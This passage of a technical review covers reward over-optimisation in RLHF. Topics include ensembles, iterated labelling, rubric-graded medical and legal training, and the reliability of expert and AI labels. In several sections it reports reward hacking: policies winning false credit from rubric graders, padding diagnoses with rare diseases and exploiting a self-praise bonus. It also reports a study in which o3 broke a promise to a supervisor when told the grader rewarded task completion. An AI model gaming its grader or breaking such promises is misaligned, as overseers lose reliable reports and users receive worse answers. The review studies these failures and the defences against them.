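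In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), conservative ensembles of reward models showed no over-optimisation with best-of-n sampling. With PPO, they matched or outperformed single reward models at every strength of the KL penalty. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computation needed by putting three output layers on one reward model, which worked about as well as three full models.

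Ono and colleagues' results are much less favourable. On summaries, their 1-billion-parameter policy finished at 6.1% with an ensemble of three reward models, worse than the 21.0% with a single one, and using larger reward models in the ensemble did not help. On general instructions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy finished at 38.3% with the ensemble, instead of 26.9%. An ensemble can only detect errors its members disagree on, so it misses any bias they all learned from the same labels.

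Ono and colleagues propose a method that needs only one reward model. For each new answer, it estimates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change before training pushed the answer's probability the other way:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖,

where A is the answer's advantage, h is the reward model's internal vector for the answer, and h̄ is the average vector for the group. The method multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the level of caution. Suppose two answers have an advantage of 0.3 and ε is 0.1. If the first is at a distance of 2 from the average, Δ is 0.15 and the answer keeps a third of its advantage. If the second is at a distance of 6, Δ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training makes this unusual answer less likely instead of more likely.

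With this method, the 1-billion-parameter model finished at 60.0%, close to its peak of 62.1%. A judge unrelated to the gold model also preferred this model to the one trained with ordinary Dr. GRPO. The method still needed a KL penalty, because it too collapsed when the penalty was very small. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with expert labels.

DPO can also use ensembles. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes training several small DPO policies on separate parts of the data and combining them cautiously. But splitting a dataset the size of the infertility team's into five parts would leave each policy with only about 300 cases.

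### Fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's latest answers addresses the cause of over-optimisation, because the reward model is then trained on the answers it has started to overrate. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model labelled the comparisons, and the researchers trained a new reward model and ran PPO again.

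Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Training each new reward model on the labels from every round and restarting the policy from the SFT model worked best. When training continued from the previous policy instead, a badly over-optimised policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

These experiments used small models and general instructions, but experts could realistically do this much labelling. Four rounds needed about 4,000 comparisons, fewer than the 7,034 questions that physicians judged for ClinAlign. A team with a fixed budget should therefore save some of its experts' time for later rounds, and keep the original SFT model so that it can start again from there.

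## Over-optimisation against AI graders in medicine and science

An AI grader that marks answers against a rubric is not trained on preference pairs, so new expert comparisons cannot correct it as they can correct a reward model. A policy can over-optimise such a grader's score in two ways. If the grader credits answers for criteria they do not meet, the policy can learn to write answers that earn this false credit. If the rubric omits or underweights something important, the policy can neglect it and still score highly, even when the grader applies the rubric correctly.

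### False credit from the grader

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured how false credit grows during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO, with a weighted rubric score as the reward. Separate runs used 12,519 medical questions and 19,806 science questions. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

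A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics, but their grades did not affect the reward. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92.1% in both fields.

Every 25 updates, the researchers listed the criteria that the grader had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the grader newly credits 20 equally weighted criteria and all three models reject 13 of them, the rate is 65%.

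| Grader during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the medical rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small models.

The steady 15–21% with the strong grader may not be exploitation at all. Graders are inconsistent on borderline criteria, which probably account for many of the new credits. The panel also makes mistakes. On separate answers marked by medical experts, the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 for agreement with the experts, where 100 is perfect, and the strong grader scored 80.2. The weak grader scored 76.3, only about four points lower, so testing on fixed answers did little to predict how differently the two graders would behave during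 training.

The false credit limited the medical policy's gains on HealthBench. With the weak grader, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 after 200 updates, then fell to 27.7 by update 450 while the grader's own scores kept rising. With the strong grader, it reached 31.9 and was still at 31.6 at update 450.

### Three recurring errors

Mahmoud and colleagues used AI models to sort 53,447 false credits by cause, and three kinds of error accounted for nearly all of them. One criterion in their rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table gives an invented answer to illustrate each error.

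| Error | Share | An answer that should fail this criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | "Plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy." (Omits the dilution.) |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Mild anaemia is common in pregnancy because the blood is diluted." (Leaves the comparison to the grader.) |
| Accepting something related but imprecise | 29.4% | "Blood volume rises considerably in pregnancy." (Right topic, wrong claim.) |

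The grader's instructions already required it to fail an answer that missed any part of a criterion, so a firmer instruction would probably not help much. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same.

Models trained to diagnose patients can exploit imprecise grading. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes a grader that favoured vague diagnoses, which match many diseases, and models that added rare diseases to every case to earn points. The researchers introduced a penalty for diagnoses that also match most of the alternatives doctors had considered and ruled out in the original case, since such diagnoses are too vague to be useful.

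A model may train for hundreds of updates before it learns to exploit a grader's bias, so a trouble-free start does not prove that the grader is safe to keep using. In a study of rubric-based training, Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the reward, such as a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer contained self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, after between 68 and 478 updates. It tended to do so sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. On HealthBench, training without an added bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

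### A cheaper signal for when to stop

Three frontier models are an expensive panel to consult throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal in the policy's own probabilities. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated the average per token of

log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question and rubric).

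This difference is normally negative, because the answers are less probable without the rubric. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. Answers written with the rubric are a useful target because the untrained medical policy earned 75% of the panel's marks with the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak grader never earned more than 38% without the rubric.

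With the weak grader, the difference stopped improving within 100 updates of the point where the panel's score peaked. In the main medical run, the difference and the panel's score both peaked at update 250, although going by the grader's own score would have meant training to the end. The difference cannot reveal a bad rubric, because its calculation assumes the rubric is correct.

### High scores on an incomplete rubric

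In the medical run with the strong grader, the three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated both policies from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
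| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length and met 60.4% of the criteria for safety disclaimers, up from 25.6%, yet their safety rating fell slightly.

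In the comparison without rubrics, the models had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down long answers with several errors. These instructions may have exaggerated the reversal. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because it uses physician-written criteria that played no part in training. In the study, "coverage" is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question, and "appropriateness" is the score on general criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

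Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on separate medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the experiment, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 updates.

One test question reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy answered with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

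The study used an AI grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to apply the physicians' criteria. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.65 for an average physician. Under another grader, GPT-5.6-luna, appropriateness also more than halved, from 33.7 to 14.4. But under a model from the same family as the training grader, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. Developers who test a policy with a model from the same family as its training grader may therefore miss most of the decline.

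### Adding up criteria or grouping them

Suppose a rubric for the fever question has ten equally weighted criteria: three on urgency, four on care at home and three on clarity. One of the urgency criteria is that the answer should advise urgent assessment for a baby under three months old. The usual reward is the share of criteria met. With a grouped rubric, an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group.

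| Answer | Urgency (3) | Home care (4) | Clarity (3) | Usual reward | Grouped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with the referral | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Long, without the referral | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Long and clear, without the referral | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Under the usual reward, both long answers score higher than the one that gives the referral, so GRPO would make them more likely. Grouping corrects the ranking for the first long answer but not the second, because points from different groups still add up.

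The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming an extra medical item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while merely rewording an answer raised it by 1.1. Any team can run this check on its own rubrics before training.

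The study's method, ProRubric, uses an AI model to sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description that ends with the conditions for failing it. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. An answer fails the emergency group if it does not recommend urgent medical evaluation. But that group has a weight of only 59 out of 233, so an answer that fails it can still earn 75% of the reward.

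| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum, plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
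| ProRubric, plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost. Rating the answer once against the whole rubric, the method Gunjal and colleagues favoured, did just as well and needs no regrouping. Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the loss.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to summing the scores of separate criteria, while Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to what the rubrics leave out. The table supports both explanations. Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 points, and adding one missing criterion to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2. However, that criterion covered nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the 8.2-point gain partly reflects training on what the test measures.

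SFT avoided the loss. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model on 26,162 example answers, each the best of six according to a rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3. The SFT model's overall HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's, but its score on medical exam questions fell from 65.2 to 59.5. A team can therefore use rubrics to select good examples instead of as a reward.

Training with a weighted sum lowered the score on the same four general criteria, such as dealing with the main request first, by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Medical criteria often give credit for merely mentioning a point, while science criteria tend to require a derivation.

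Even the decline in science depends on which model is judging. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always preferred the trained science model, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in about 90% of the pairs it could decide. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges seem to have weighed these qualities differently.

### Rubric dropout and stronger graders

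Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make shortcuts less reliable by removing a random share of the criteria from the reward at each update. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion earns points only some of the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still tends to score higher.

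They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, to track quality. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy. The late scores are averages over updates 400 to 600.

| Test | Peak, no dropout | Late, no dropout | Late, 30% dropout | Late, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
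| ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given better scores than continuing to train with dropout, especially in science. The medical evidence is also weak. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, 50% dropout raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1.

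Removing too many criteria can lower scores. With 60% dropout, the medical score was 0.5 points lower than with no dropout. Duplicate criteria also weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which raised the late scores of the 8-billion-parameter policy by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

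There is better evidence that false credit can be reduced with a stronger grader than with dropout. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the strong grader kept the exploitation rate low, and the model trained with it scored 3.9 points higher on HealthBench at update 450 than the model trained with the weak grader. The strong grader also more than halved the fall in overall quality that the panel saw when judging without rubrics. Neither study tested the two remedies together. Dropout needs no extra calls to the grader, so a team that cannot afford a stronger grader could try it at little cost.

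Neither a stronger grader nor dropout repairs a bad rubric. A stronger grader still awards points for a long list of home-care advice, and dropout removes the referral criterion as often as any other. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair rubric defects before training starts. A KL penalty can also help when combined with a better reward. With ProRubric and a moderate penalty, appropriateness stayed at 48.0 and coverage rose to 30.5, though this gain was a little less than half of ProRubric's usual gain.

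In these medical experiments, only AI models judged the trained policies. Clinicians confirmed the gains in TherapyGym, so a high score from an AI grader can reflect real improvement. A small blind comparison by clinicians would help settle whether the longer medical answers are worse.

### Do models learn to please their grader?

A policy can exploit a grader without having learned anything about graders. For example, if long lists earn high rewards, GRPO makes long lists more likely. A more capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

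The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took a version of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that they needed for a coding task. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

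| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what the documents said about the grader. In similar tests with harmless differences in coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training, while the relative influence of users and OpenAI's leadership changed much less. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the grader's average influence was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a version of Kimi K2.5 with similar training changed far less, so learning to cheat does not always have such a broad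 effect.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, which did not include medicine. The medical policies in the rubric experiments were much smaller than o3, and simple reinforcement of long answers can explain their behaviour. But a hospital that trains a frontier model against an AI grader could adapt the test. It would train one copy of the model on documents stating that the grader rewards long answers and clinicians prefer short ones, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. If each copy then gave answers of the length the grader supposedly rewards, good marks from a similar grader would be poor evidence of how the model will answer clinicians.

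## How reliable are expert and AI preference labels?

Checking an AI grader requires comparing it with experts, who often disagree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. In each case, two or more physicians judged whether a model's answer met one criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Choosing the better of two answers, as preference labelling requires, is not obviously easier. In ClinAlign, two physicians agreed on the better answer only about 70% of the time.

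### What explains the physicians' disagreement

Little of the disagreement came from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% of the variation, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the individual case. No two medical specialties differed significantly, and a statistical model that used features such as answer length and criterion wording was only slightly better than chance at predicting which cases would divide physicians.

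Missing information was the clearest cause. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording in a question more than doubled the odds that physicians disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when none of them knows the right treatment. But these factors explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer, more complete questions would not remove most of it.

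### Which disagreements are errors

If two clinicians choose different answers to the question about a first seizure, one of them may have misread an answer. The question may also leave out something important, such as the patient's medication, so they made different assumptions. Or both may have understood everything, but one values a full explanation while the other wants a quick recommendation.

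When clinicians' preference labels disagree, a team should remove only the disagreement caused by misreading as noise. If context is missing, the team can add it, or leave the question unchanged and prefer answers that ask for the missing facts. A difference of professional opinion is information about what clinicians want, which a majority vote would discard. The team can preserve it with a soft label, such as 60% for one answer, or train separate models for groups that want different things.

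Borgohain and Mariathas could not measure careless error, because no physician judged the same case twice, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its upper limit. If every case had one right verdict and each physician independently got 13% of them wrong, two physicians would disagree 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23% of the time, enough to explain all the disagreement. On questions without uncertainty, an error rate of 7% would be enough. If physicians are about equally careful with all questions, their rate of careless error cannot be much above 7%, and something else must cause the extra disagreement when context is missing.

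Experts can be much less consistent on difficult cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated the diagnosis only 53% of the time. A team can measure its own experts' consistency by showing each of them some pairs twice, weeks apart and with the answers in the opposite order. When two experts disagree, a short conversation will often reveal whether one made a mistake, they assumed different facts, or they want different things.

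### How random errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose 90% of clinicians prefer answer A to answer B, but 20% of the labels are flipped at random. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons A wins, so the flipped labels reduce the gap from 2.20 to 1.05. The table applies the same calculation to other preferences.

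| True preference for A | True reward gap | Recorded preference | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 |

The better answer is still preferred in every row, so training can succeed even when many labels are wrong. But label errors shrink the strongest preferences most. An answer that 99% of clinicians would reject, perhaps because of a dangerous dose, should have a much lower reward than one that 90% would reject. The true reward gaps differ by 2.40, but the inferred gaps differ by only 0.30, so the reward hardly distinguishes a dangerous fault from an ordinary one.

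The smaller gap also weakens training. If the SFT model produces A 20% of the time and β is 1, the best policy produces A 69% of the time with the true gap of 2.20, but only 42% with the inferred gap of 1.05. Reducing β to 0.48 would correct for this in this pair but not in the others, because label flips shrink each gap by a different proportion.

### How reward models and DPO respond to noise

Reward model training and DPO give most weight to pairs where the model's ranking contradicts the label. Early in training, these are mostly pairs the model has not yet learned, but as training continues, a growing share of them are mislabelled.

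Zhang and colleagues found that DPO can memorise random labels more easily than a reward model can. A reward model is therefore more likely to treat an isolated wrong label as noise, while DPO may fit the policy to it. But a reward model offers less protection when errors follow a pattern.

If a team knows the error rate ε, it can correct for random flips in both methods by replacing σ(gap) in the loss with

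ε + (1 − 2ε) · σ(gap).

With ε = 0.2, a recorded preference of 74% now leads to the correct gap of 2.20. If a model correctly favours an answer by 3 but the pair is labelled the other way, the correction also reduces the pair's weight in training from 0.95 to 0.12. But the correction works only if ε measures real errors. If clinicians made no mistakes and split 74 to 26, it would wrongly turn that split into 90% agreement.

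*Conformal Feedback Alignment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each preference pair by how reliable its two answers appear to be. An answer counts as more reliable if the model that wrote it gives it a high probability, or gives similar answers when asked repeatedly. The weight multiplies the pair's loss in reward-model training or in DPO. On three general datasets, the weighting raised GPT-4o's ratings of the trained models by 0.3 to 1.5 points out of 100 with PPO and by 0.5 to 1.6 with DPO.

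The similar gains suggest that both methods benefit slightly from weighting. In a specialist field, however, weighting could make the results worse. A general model may confidently repeat a common medical misconception, and pairs containing it would then get more weight than pairs containing an unusual but correct answer.

### From poor agreement to near-expert agreement

Early AI graders agreed with specialists only a little more often than chance. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose between GPT-4o's and GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

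| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with experts, when instructed to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

The expert instruction gives an improvement of one question in 25. The written explanations are more informative. A psychologist called one answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a few vague symptoms, the kind of problem GPT-4 often overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted short answers that a worried patient could follow.

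The worst published result comes from law. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the entrance exam for the Polish body that hears appeals about public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on an invented case. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments out of 100, with a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

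| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee | GPT-4o | Committee, use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o, use of law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

A preference pair uses only the difference between two marks, so a grader that gave every answer 50 points too many would still produce the same labels. GPT-4o's marks would make poor labels because it reversed the committee's order of the best two judgments and reduced the gap between GPT-4.1 and Bielik from 29 points to 3. However, there were only three judgments, and the committee may have been harsher because it knew that AI models had written them.

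Newer graders do much better on short medical questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used 3,800 flashcards that German medical students study for exams. Five models filled in the missing part of each card, and ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect. All ten marked the same 200 cards, and nine AI graders marked the full set. The table gives κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

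| Compared with the physicians' majority verdict | κ | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One physician, against the other nine | 0.709 | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% |

The best grader agreed with the majority about as closely as a typical physician did. This is good evidence that AI models can check short factual answers, but not that they can compare two treatment plans. Reliability also depended heavily on the choice of grader, and the small models that a hospital could most easily run itself were the least reliable. Combining graders hardly helped. The best group of five that Philipp and colleagues found scored 0.695 by majority vote, almost the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

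Graders also rarely abstained. Physicians could do so when they lacked the expertise to judge an answer, and the median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained. A team that wants to send difficult cases to experts will therefore need another way to find them, such as the reward model margins used in RLTHF.

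### LegalRewardBench

In October 2026, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, released a test of graders and reward models in Chinese law. It contains 1,331 preference pairs from 41 kinds of task, including reciting statutes, analysing evidence, predicting sentences and drafting indictments. They built it in four steps:

1. About 30 models answered legal questions that had reference answers, and annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question.
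2. A program or an AI model scored the answers. For a predicted prison sentence, for example, the program deducted one point out of 100 for each month of error.
3. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least 10%, and required the better one to be in the top half.
4. Five master's students in law checked the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the student agreed with the automatic preference.

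Claude Opus 4.7 did best, choosing the preferred answer in 86.9% of pairs. GPT-5.5 scored 83.7%. The best reward model, trained to judge answers but not specifically legal ones, scored 78.3%.

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are the safest choice for judging legal answers. That is reasonable practical advice, but the specialised models had at most 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading general models. At the same size, reward-model training helped slightly. Qwen3-8B scored 75.7% as an ordinary grader, and a reward model built on it scored 78.1%.

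Giving the grader a reference answer helped more, raising Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. The researchers also trained two small models on about 39,000 legal pairs that GPT-5.2 had labelled using reference answers.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Instructions and a reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |
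| Trained to write a verdict | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Trained as a conventional reward model | 73.0% | 72.6% |

A reference answer helped Qwen3-8B more than training on 39,000 pairs did, and conventional reward-model training made the model worse. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were closer. Reference answers helped most in tasks with definite answers. In legal drafting, they lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, perhaps because the models penalised good documents that differed from the reference. The comparison also favours reference answers, since the rubrics used to determine the correct labels came from the same references.

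The results may overstate how accurate AI graders are in general. An AI model scored most of the answers, and the researchers removed the pairs where a person disagreed with the automatic preference. Other AI graders would probably make the same mistakes on some of those pairs. For example, if the researchers had removed one pair in five, and Claude Opus 4.7 would have done no better than chance on those, its score on all the original pairs would have been 79.5% instead of 86.9%.

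Graders were also tested on two other legal tests, where they picked what they judged the best of four answers from Qwen3-4B. Their ranking by the quality of these picks closely matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench. The best grader raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, while the worst left it about the same. Each test used only 50 questions.

### Graders that favour their own answers

A grader may favour its own answers or those of a related model. Philipp and colleagues tested this by comparing each grader's marks with those that graders from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five graders accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than the unrelated graders did. In five of six comparisons, graders also favoured answers from a related model, by 4 to 12 points.

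Some of this could be general leniency, since a grader that is more lenient than others towards all answers will also accept more of its own. Separating leniency from self-preference would require subtracting the grader's leniency towards unrelated models' answers.

Huang and colleagues found no self-preference in law, where graders chose their own answers less often than the correct labels did. This result does not rule out self-preference, because random mistakes alone can produce it. Suppose a strong model wrote the better answer in 80% of its pairs and, as a grader, makes random mistakes in 15%. It will choose its own answer in 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of pairs, so it will appear biased against itself by 9 points.

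The risk depends on where the answers come from. In GRPO, the same policy writes every answer in a group, so a fixed bonus from the grader for that policy's answers cancels out. In a DPO dataset with answers from several models, a bonus for one model's answers can decide which answer is labelled as preferred. A team building such a dataset should choose a grader unrelated to the models that wrote the answers, or at least compare the grader's labels with experts' choices separately for each model.

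### Covering rare cases

A model cannot learn from labels about cases that are missing from the data, even if every label is correct. If a condition appears in one of every 1,000 questions, a random set of 2,000 pairs will contain two examples on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. Experts therefore need to list the rare but dangerous cases and add them deliberately, as the infertility team did with 50 rare cases.

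To find other gaps, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested a reward model on human-labelled pairs, then searched a large pool for similar pairs, retrieving more for those the model scored less well. The number depended on p, the probability the model gave to the preferred answer winning. They retrieved eight pairs when p was 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, when it was higher. A pair with p = 0.7 led to three more, and a pair with p = 0.95 to only one. AI graders then labelled the new pairs, using prompts that included similar human-labelled examples.

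This directs effort to the reward model's weak points, but only those that the human-labelled pairs reveal. A rare disease missing from those pairs will never trigger a search. The researchers used general data and did not test rare cases.

### Style differences that give away the label

If preferred answers usually look different from rejected ones, a model can learn from their appearance rather than their content. In LegalRewardBench, the preferred answers are a third longer on average, and almost 90% longer in tasks such as predicting criminal sentences. The problem is worse when one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, as in Savage and colleagues' summaries.

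Reward models can depend heavily on such cues. RM-Bench measures this by varying the style of right and wrong answers. A 70-billion-parameter reward model picked the right answer 92.1% of the time when the style favoured it, but only 54.0% when the style favoured the wrong one. The 8-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on carefully selected pairs scored 97.0% and 86.5%, so better data can greatly reduce the problem.

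A team can test its preference pairs by training a simple classifier to predict the preferred answer from length and formatting alone. If the classifier does much better than chance, the team can sample both answers from the same model, or balance the data so that the preferred answer is shorter in about half the pairs.

### How different the two answers should be

A preference label may depend on small differences of taste or on chance when the two answers are almost equally good. Experts will agree when one answer is obviously bad, but the model probably ranks that pair correctly already and learns little from it. LegalRewardBench's 10% rule is a sensible way to make a test with dependable labels, but nobody tested whether a 10% gap is best for training.

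The right gap between the two answers also depends on what the pair is meant to teach. To stop a model from making a dangerous mistake, a team can pair an answer containing the mistake with a corrected one, which gives a clear label even if the texts are nearly identical. To teach judgment about emphasis or explanation, the team needs two acceptable answers, and several experts should compare them because opinions will differ. For training, there is more evidence that the preferred answer should be good in its own right, since Pan and colleagues found that better preferred answers consistently improved DPO.

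### More pairs or better pairs

Liu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that careful selection of preference pairs matters more than quantity. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 checked and filtered pairs beat the previous best open one, which had 70 billion parameters. Those pairs made up 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version of the dataset.

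In one experiment, human checking raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 points for checking by AI models alone. The resources available to the human annotators also made a large difference.

| Human annotators' resources | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting reward model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
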